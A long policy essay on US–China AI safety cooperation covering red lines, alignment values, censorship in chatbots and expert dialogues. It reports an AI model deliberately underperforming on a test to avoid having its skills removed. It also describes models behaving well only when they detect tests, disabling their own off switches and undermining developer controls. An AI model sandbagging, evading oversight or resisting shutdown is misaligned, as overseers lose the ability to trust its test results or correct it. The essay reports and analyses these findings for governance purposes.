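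The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly. The text does not specify the red lines, but its organisers, three research and advocacy groups in France and the United States, separately gave examples such as AI in command of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

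That choice made the call easier to sign but harder to act on. For example, many of the signatories would put mass surveillance near the top of a list of red lines, but the Chinese government, which uses AI for public security, would be unlikely to accept it. The scientists in Beijing, by contrast, had kept to dangers that didn't implicate anyone. By early December 2026, four weeks before the deadline, governments had announced no agreement on red lines.

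### Why deception is hard to test

The red line on deception is the hardest to apply, and the other four depend on it because a system that can hide its abilities can pass any test meant to detect them.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models, gives an example of the behaviour. The researchers told models to pursue progress in mathematics and then gave them a multiplication test. Before the test, the models could read a document saying that any model scoring above 50 per cent would have its arithmetic skills removed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored 99 per cent when a high score was welcome and 34 per cent when it would trigger the removal.

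That did not cross the Beijing line, although most people would call it deception, because the line covers only what a system hides about the other four dangers, and multiplication is not one of them. If a model did the same on a test of virus design, the line would cover it, but the testers would have to tell concealment from ignorance. Apollo's researchers could do so because they already knew that the model could multiply. Testers trying to find out whether a new model can design a virus don't know the answer in advance.

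Governments would also have to decide whether intention matters. The scientists in Beijing wrote about systems that cause people to misunderstand, which a badly designed test could do even if the model wasn't scheming. In version 3.0, TC260 described models that "actively deceive" (主动欺骗) their evaluators. Under TC260's wording, an inspector would have to show something like a purpose, perhaps from the model's written reasoning. An inspector using the scientists' wording would only have to show that people were misled, but might condemn a model for its testers' mistakes.

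The word "consistently" also matters, because deception too rare to show up in tests can still happen often in use. Testers who run 1,000 trials and catch no deception can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of deception is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handled a million relevant requests a day could still deceive people about 3,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which version 3.0's examples give reason to doubt. If a model recognised 900 of the 1,000 trials as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only 100 trials would be informative, and the testers could rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. They would not know which 100 those were. Better disguised tests and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings help, but no number of clean results can prove that a model capable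 of skilled deception is behaving honestly.

The red line also applies only to AI systems, not to their developers. A company that knew its model could plan a cyberattack but told the regulator it couldn't would not have crossed the line.

### Lines without numbers

Critics of red lines say that a ban on "serious" or "undue" behaviour forbids nothing until it includes a number, because each side would judge that its own models had complied and its rival's had not. China's farmland rule works as a red line because satellites can be used to check whether the country still has 120 million hectares. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons sets no such figure. It allows germs and toxins in any quantity that has a peaceful justification, and it provides no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

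Supporters can answer with the history of chemical weapons. In 1925 governments banned their use in war, without setting thresholds or providing for inspectors. A detailed treaty followed in 1993. It limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medical research, and sends inspectors to check. Negotiators could work out quantities because governments already agreed that poison gas was unacceptable. A vague ban can therefore prepare for a precise one, although a 68-year delay would be long for AI.

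Some red lines also don't need a numerical threshold. A rule that no system may disable its own off switch is as clear as most laws, and version 3.0 already describes models disabling theirs. Legislators have begun to set thresholds where they are needed. California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. It also covers models that evade their developers' control. Several AI companies have published thresholds for their own models.

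*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), an article by a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, compares the accident to be avoided with Chernobyl. It proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. These terms come from nuclear engineering, and American regulators use them too.

California's numbers measure harm, such as fifty deaths, which can be counted only afterwards. For a permanent loss of control, that would be too late. A useful threshold would have to measure a model's ability beforehand, for example the share of attempts in which it copies itself to a guarded computer without help. Chinese and American testers could measure that separately and compare results without handing over any model. They would still have to agree on how well guarded the computer should be and whether the limit is one success in ten or one in a thousand. TC260 has promised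 to study consensus norms for catastrophic risks, so American officials could ask which figure it has in mind.

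## Alignment, and the question of whose values

When engineers call an AI system aligned, they may mean that it does what its operator intends, or that it follows a set of moral or political values. Chinese and American specialists can discuss the first meaning as an engineering problem, but the second raises the disagreement between their governments again, because someone has to choose the values.

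Suppose hospitals in Chengdu and Cleveland both use an AI agent to schedule operations. If the agent misreads the surgeons' priorities, staff in both cities will want the same fix. But if a nurse asks the agent to help organise a petition against the hospital's managers, engineers can't determine the correct response until someone has decided whether AI should help with petitions.

The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent" uses the narrower, engineering sense of alignment, but doesn't specify whose intent. A model's user, the company that built it and the state may want different things, and someone must rank their intentions before the model can follow them. So even this sense involves some politics, although two countries can work on the methods and leave the ranking to each operator.

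Researchers already borrow alignment methods across borders. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2025) discusses American and Chinese techniques side by side. In one OpenAI experiment, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are, and GPT-4 kept much of its ability. Aligner, a method from Peking University, trains a small model to correct a larger one's answers. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. An engineer can explain any of these methods without mentioning democracy or socialism, and can replace the list of principles with a different one.

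### China's rule on "core socialist values"

The Chinese Communist Party announced twelve core socialist values in 2012, including harmony, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. Most Americans could endorse nearly all of them in the abstract. But the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) ties "core socialist values" to a list of banned content. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same clause bans terrorist propaganda, obscenity and false information, so it combines *anquan* as political security with protections that most governments want.

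Chinese regulators softened their rule on generative AI before it took effect in August 2023. The April draft required generated content to "embody" the core socialist values (Irene Zhang, *China's New AI Regulations*, 2023). The final version asks companies to take effective measures towards such goals and drops a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. Regulators can still punish companies under other laws or suspend a service.

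The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and universities that only develop or use a model internally. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard with 31 listed risks, describes how to test a model.

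| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of them |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | The model refuses no more than 5% |

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to discuss the country's political system and history while avoiding the forbidden content.

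The 90 per cent mark is an average, so a model can fail every question on one topic and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern incitement to subversion, a model that fails all 50 loses only 2.5 percentage points. Regulators seem to examine politics more closely than the average requires. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that the regulator's audit teams concentrated on politically sensitive questions.

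### The American order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed in July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question.

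| | Chinese measures, 2023 | American order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services open to the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension of the service and, for crimes, prosecution | Loss of the contract, with the company paying to remove the model |
| Courts | Cannot strike down the rule as unconstitutional | Can hear a constitutional challenge |
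| Private speech | A company may not offer the public a model that breaks the rule | A company may sell a model with any politics to other customers |

The comparison holds in one important respect, because both governments use their power to influence what models say about politics. Trump's order requires neutrality but also takes a side. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (CBCF, 2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Because the federal government is a large customer, a company might change its model for everyone rather than maintain a separate version for the government.

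But the order says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate private models, and the differences in the table are large. An American company can give up a federal contract and go on selling a model that contradicts the president, while a Chinese company has no such choice in its home market.

### What Chinese and American models answer

Pan and Xu asked each of nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

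The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker. The gap remained when Pan and Xu asked in English. They warn that their design cannot prove that regulation caused the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rule took effect. However, that is only one model, and all nine are now old.

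Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and then changed only the cities and the name of the government. The models refused the following shares of the English requests.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
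| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and referred the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express a view (59.7 per cent against 32.6 per cent). They even refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier studies found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might lead people to organise.

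The models were cruder than those censors and refused 42 per cent of critical requests that involved no organising, even though they could usually tell these apart from requests that did. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, the three models that always cooperated recognised such criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues could not show that Chinese models as a group are especially reluctant about politics compared with other harmful subjects. They found a gap of 18.4 percentage points, but randomly shuffling the eight models' nationalities would produce a gap at least as large about a quarter of the time. The American models' greater caution about China is unexplained, though their developers may have wanted to protect users who could face arrest there.

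Counting refusals can mislead, because a model may refuse a request to spread propaganda either to prevent harm or to avoid the topic. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) addresses this by comparing requests involving harmless political claims with requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the nineteen models treated the two much alike, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical (83 per cent) than when they were harmless (70 per cent). Refusal rates also depend on which questions are asked. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a much wider range of subjects, DeepSeek refused under 3 per cent of requests in both English and Chinese, so someone who never asked about Chinese politics would hardly notice its restrictions.

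Whether a model was Chinese or American made little difference to its answers on moral questions. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had answered. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They ran each survey 20 times per model in each condition and measured how closely the pattern of answers matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

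All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values questions, their average match with Americans was 0.30 higher, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also narrowed the gap only slightly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the causes include the amount of English text online, training on American models' output, and the American practice of training models to be "harmless".

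The result is better evidence about private morality than about politics, because Chinese respondents did not answer the survey's questions on political regimes. The first survey also distinguishes poorly between the two countries. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that state media in the training data helps to explain this. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the effect extends to American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A model can therefore express American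 views on divorce, apply Chinese limits on petitions, and describe the Chinese government differently depending on the language of the question.

### Harmony and co-alignment

Some Chinese scholars reject the idea that alignment means imposing a fixed set of human values on a machine. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to be able and willing to revise those values, so they want people and AI to shape shared values together. They call this "super co-alignment". People would keep the final decision, and automated tools would find and explain where a model's values differ from theirs. The model would also need a sense of self and empathy, so that it avoided harming people because it understood what harm is.

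They draw on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. In their reading, an AI system has neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. Training on human feedback is supposed to teach it to know one from the other, but they argue that present systems only process information and cannot know anything in Wang's sense. In the society they imagine, people would respect an AI's privacy, AI would protect people's safety, and each would respect the other's rights and autonomy.

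The proposal is risky because it would let an AI system help rewrite the values people are supposed to judge it by. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that a system which understands other minds well can use that skill to deceive them.

Confucian writers start from disagreement among people. In Georgetown University's *Confucius as a Cosmopolitan*, the philosopher David Wong quotes the saying that exemplary persons "seek harmony not sameness". An early Chinese text compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients. In *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, Xie applies the idea to AI and doubts that any universal standard of alignment is tenable. On this view, a model advising a family about an elderly parent would weigh duty, independence and cost differently for different households.

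Chinese philosophers differ in their attitudes to AI. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song describes some as less alarmed than their Western counterparts, but finds Confucians the most worried, especially about machines taking over the care of elderly parents. Sun Kaiqi (2026) goes further than most by treating people and AI as two balanced "subjects" and writing about "reverse value alignment".

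The Chinese state's rules don't express these ideas, although public money supports some of the work, including Zeng's. Xi's demand that AI stay "always under human control" leaves little room for machines with rights and autonomy. The state also uses "harmony" differently. After Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made a "harmonious society" an official goal, Chinese internet users began to joke that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. In the old text about the soup, a minister creates harmony by telling the ruler what is wrong with his plans, but a chatbot that did the same would have trouble passing the national standard.

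### Fair procedures, and who controls them

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, gave an influential liberal answer to the question of whose values AI should follow. He argued that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so the task is to find principles they can accept as fair despite their different beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. He considered three ways to do this: looking for an overlapping consensus, perhaps around human rights; asking what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society; and combining people's views by a method such as voting.

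Gabriel and colleagues later tested the veil of ignorance in experiments with about 2,500 people, who chose a principle for an AI assistant in a simple harvesting game. Those who did not know their own position in the game more often wanted the assistant to help whoever was worst off. If China and the United States tried the same exercise, their officials would choose rules for political speech without knowing whether they would be members of the government or protesters in Beijing.

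Bashir finds the focus on procedure reasonable but objects that Gabriel largely leaves open who would control the procedures and put the principles into effect. This gap is serious between rival states because neither would accept the other as judge. Beijing could say the Party already speaks for the Chinese people, and Washington could say an election has settled the matter. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Democratizing Value Alignment*, Huang, Papyshev and Wong (2024) call constitutional AI and training on human feedback "authoritarian" because these methods give too little weight to the range of human opinion.

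In *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, David Wong (2025) argues that a Rawlsian overlapping consensus does little to settle concrete disputes between cultures, and prefers a "toolkit" of values, weighed case by case. A toolkit is more flexible, but a company training one model for a billion people still has to decide what the model does by default.

### Can rivals share methods without sharing values?

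The case for sharing alignment methods with a rival can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. The same methods can make a model follow almost any instructions or code.
2. A country that adopts a method can keep its own code.
3. Each country is safer if the other's models do what their operators intend.
4. That gain outweighs any help the methods give to censorship, propaganda or repression.
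5. Rivals should therefore share alignment methods, even if they do not share values.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The Chinese standard recommends fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to correct unsafe answers, and American companies use both to stop their models from helping people make weapons. But this flexibility is also the main objection to sharing these methods. The same training that teaches a model to follow a style guide or refuse questions about nerve gas can also teach it to praise a leader or refuse to help with a petition.

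The second premise is true of a method described in a paper, but less true of a finished model. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions built into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, go wherever the model is downloaded. The researchers could not tell, however, how many of the restrictions they found were in the weights. If Haslett and colleagues are right about the causes, American moral attitudes entered Chinese models through shared data without any government agreeing to it. Countries that want to keep their own codes should therefore be more cautious about exchanging training data than techniques.

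The risk of accidents supports the third premise, because Americans would be safer if a Chinese AI agent stopped when its operator told it to, whatever they thought of the operator. But the risk of deliberate attacks counts against it, since a hostile government would also prefer a cyberweapon that follows orders.

The fourth premise depends on the method, so which safety research to share matters more than whether to share any. Chinese companies already know the standard training techniques, so explaining them would add little to the state's power. A test of whether an agent accepts being switched off would also be of little use to a censor. A new technique for finding and suppressing a particular subject inside a model would be much more useful to a censor, and it could equally help an American administration enforce its own idea of neutrality.

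Better alignment could also make censorship harder to notice. Suppose people send a Chinese model 1,000 political requests, 100 for help with organising and 900 for help with expressing an opinion. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, it would refuse about 60 of the organising requests and 293 of the others. A model that perfectly followed a ban on helping people organise would refuse all 100 organising requests and nothing else. Total refusals would fall by more than two-thirds, from 353 to 100, and most users would find the model freer, but nobody could use it to organise a petition.

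## Safety as a global public good, and the experts who argue for it

Since 2023, groups of Chinese and Western scientists have called AI safety a "global public good". The phrase comes from economics, where a good is public if its supplier cannot keep anyone from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Street lighting is an everyday example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as global examples.

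"AI safety" covers several different things, and not all of them have both features.

| | Can its owner keep others out? | Does one user leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low risk of AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| A published test of whether an agent resists being switched off | No | No | Public |
| The same test, if its author keeps it secret | Yes | No | Club |
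| The computers and specialists needed to run the test | Yes | Yes | Private |

People tend to spend too little on public goods, because each can wait for someone else to pay. Suppose a research project would cost 100 million dollars and reduce the world's expected losses from AI accidents by 300 million, with the United States and China each saving a quarter of that. Neither would pay for the project alone, since it would spend 100 million to save 75 million. If they split the cost, each would gain 25 million. But a country that expected to save 120 million would gain even by paying the full cost itself. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers may sometimes be in that position on AI safety.

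Some public goods need only one successful supplier. If a laboratory finds a reliable way to make AI agents obey a stop command and publishes it, everyone can use it without any agreement between governments. Other public goods depend on whoever does worst. Disease control is one, because an outbreak can start in the country with the weakest health system. Containing dangerous AI agents is probably another, since American research gives no protection against a Chinese company that ignores it, and vice versa. Rivals therefore have more reason to cooperate on using safety methods than on discovering them.

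### What Beijing means by a public good

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an "international public good" (国际公共产品). Chinese leaders had for years used the term to describe the Belt and Road Initiative, their programme of building roads, ports and railways abroad. Used this way, the term means something a generous state provides, and it presents China as that state.

Xi described AI itself as a public good, while the scientists use the term for safety, and the two goals can conflict. A Chinese company that gives away a powerful model is providing the public good Xi described, but if the model can help someone make a pathogen, safety may require the company to withhold it.

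The Chinese versions of joint statements by Chinese and Western AI scientists have moved towards the Chinese government's wording. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives their first joint statement in both languages. It translates "global public good" as 共同利益, "common interest". The Chinese version of their Venice statement a year later used 公共产品, "public good", the term used by economists and by Xi. In the same year, Chinese academics led by Wang and Jia published a working report on AI safety as a public good. Blomquist and colleagues say that the report treats the ability to govern AI as the good that countries should share, and that it stresses balanced development. Most of that is compatible with the Chinese government's position.

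Scientists have their own reasons to like the phrase "global public good". The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that they regard their findings as common property, and AI researchers have usually posted papers and code for anyone to use.

The phrase "global public good" is less persuasive in Trump's Washington because its supporters usually link it to global governance, which the administration rejects. Some people who care about AI safety also criticize the phrase. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies may also invest less in research they expect to have to give away. Poorer countries have heard similar language in climate negotiations, where they feared paying for a problem richer countries had caused. Governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated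 responsibilities", under which richer countries must do more.

### When safety research makes AI stronger

Security officials raise a different objection, that safety research can also make AI more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots less likely to give dangerous answers, but also more useful and easier to sell. Better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could help engineers find a hidden fault or build a stronger model. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox".

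It can change whether a country gains from sharing. In the example above, each country gained 25 million dollars by splitting the cost. If American officials believed that the project would also help Chinese companies catch up, and put the harm to the United States at 40 million, they would expect to lose 15 million and would refuse. Whether both countries expect to gain therefore depends on which research they share.

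*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in each of four areas could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | What rivals might work on | Main worry | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model | A partner could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later, or learn how a data centre protects itself | Easier |
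| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for guarding a model against theft | A state could bend the standards to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or a shared computing centre | A partner could use it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | The tests could reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities | Harder |

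The practical worry about evaluations is that sharing a testing method can also mean sharing a way to make models better. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it. One early method was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them. They also point to Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union how to build basic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an underground nuclear explosion at its test site, to try out methods for checking compliance with a treaty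 that the two governments had signed in 1974 and would bring into force in 1990.

The ranking reflects the judgment of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, who assessed the risks of cooperation without comparing the benefits. A Chinese security official might disagree that verification is one of the easier areas, since it could bring American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The ranking also fits poorly with Bessent's plans, because he expects the official dialogue to include an exchange on testing. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event in October discussing how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape, and how to assess models that behave differently when they notice a test.

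Researchers have collaborated across borders without waiting for officials. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although Americans still wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most prominent effort to turn this kind of contact into advice for governments is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

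The Oxford participants asked governments to make developers register powerful models, and asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the five red lines. The scientists then presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, took up the public-good argument directly. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, was co-host. Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed too, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked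 states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from the contest over capabilities. They made three main proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** Each country should have an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on the registration of models, incident reports and "tripwires". It could later enforce standards, for instance by denying market access to those who ignored them.
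- **Safety assurance.** A developer whose model passes an agreed level of capability should have to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe, before releasing it. Independent auditors would check the argument, and monitoring would continue after release.
- **Verification research.** Governments and philanthropists should pay for methods of checking what developers, and eventually other states, say about their AI systems. The methods might include audits, tamper-proof records and devices built into chips.

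The texts in circulation differ on how much money the funds should get. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, prints a version that sets a target of a third of AI research and development spending. The archived statement has only "a significant fraction". The number matters because the funds would be a public good that someone has to pay for.

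At their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the participants narrowed their subject to deception. The Safe AI Forum held the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended. They wrote in their statement that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and called for red lines that outsiders can verify and an international body to coordinate the checking. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design.

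The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after, and treated both as a warning about loss of control. They asked states to recognise a common threat.

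Bessent described his talks with He Lifeng in New York a few months later in much the same way. Bessent may have picked up the experts' argument, but the new models' hacking abilities were alarming enough that officials and scientists could have reached the same conclusion separately.

The scientists have also made their case outside these meetings. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Three weeks later, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The Venice statement had included a similar request two years earlier, and no such body exists yet.

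### The Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026

Singapore's government has tried something less ambitious, inviting more than 100 people in April 2025 to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. It held a second meeting in May 2026. Blomquist and colleagues had suggested that countries outside the main rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", which fairly describes Singapore's role.

The table compares *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It lists participants by employer because neither edition gives their nationalities.

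| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries present | 11 | 13 |
| Research areas | Assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release | The same, plus making society more resilient |
| Chinese institutions | Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry |
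| American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Scale AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Scale AI |
| American universities and think tanks, among others | MIT, Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, RAND | Berkeley, Harvard, Brookings |
| US federal government | Nobody | Nobody |
| Other public bodies, among others | Safety institutes from Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore; the EU's AI Office | Safety institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea; the EU's AI Office; India's IT ministry |

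The most important addition is contributors from China's large technology companies. In 2025 the Chinese contributors were mostly academics, who could recommend a method but, unlike Alibaba and ByteDance, could not put it into a product used by millions. However, all contributors took part as individuals, so their employers made no commitments. The absence of American officials also matters, because the US government would have to approve an exchange with China.

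The 2026 edition pays more attention to AI agents and to models that anyone can download. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. The main report calls for clear red lines on abilities that could undermine human control. It also warns that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check.

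What experts call for has also changed, which affects the public-good argument. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues mainly wanted more research. A year later Casper and Mindermann observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. For sexual abuse images, for example, the science is fairly mature but companies have not adopted common safeguards. If this is true more widely, the problem is less a lack of knowledge, which countries can share freely, than each company's unwillingness to pay to use it, which sharing more research will not change.

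Both editions leave out policy, which made agreement easier because nobody had to decide who would pay or who would inspect whom. The editors also avoided arguing over definitions by stating how they would use terms such as "alignment" and "AI agent" without claiming that theirs were better than others. Officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator, writing in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, hoped that the 2025 text would give countries a "common language". On the five-level scale, the experts have reached a shared definition of several terms, but their governments have not.

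### From the Brookings–Tsinghua talks to Lima

Statements like these deserve an official's attention only if they can change what governments do. The strongest recent claim of such influence concerns the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying led it. In December 2020 they published a pair of essays on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and on which targets should be off limits to them. The meetings continued, with one in Dubai in November 2025. Participants in such talks have claimed some credit for the Lima agreement.

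The public record supports part of this. Experts from both countries were discussing human control of AI in weapons well before their presidents did. But the Biden administration had already adopted the nuclear rule and publicly asked China to match it, so it did not need the experts to suggest it. If the talks made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where they may have persuaded officials that the American request was not a trap. No public Chinese document shows that this happened.

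In its readout of the Lima meeting, the White House presented the presidents' agreement on AI risks as building on the official AI dialogue and on each country's support for the other's UN resolution. It did not mention unofficial talks, but that omission proves little, since governments seldom credit think tanks in a readout. Participants in such talks have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and officials have a reason to leave it out.

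Even a participant with good access could not easily tell which conversation had mattered. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. IDAIS scientists were talking to Chinese officials at about the same time. A Chinese official who heard the same idea from several foreign groups might have been persuaded by all, some or none of them.

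### How Moscow came to accept limits on missile defence

Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the one that limited defences against ballistic missiles. That treaty is the best test of the comparison because Soviet leaders initially rejected the argument for it.

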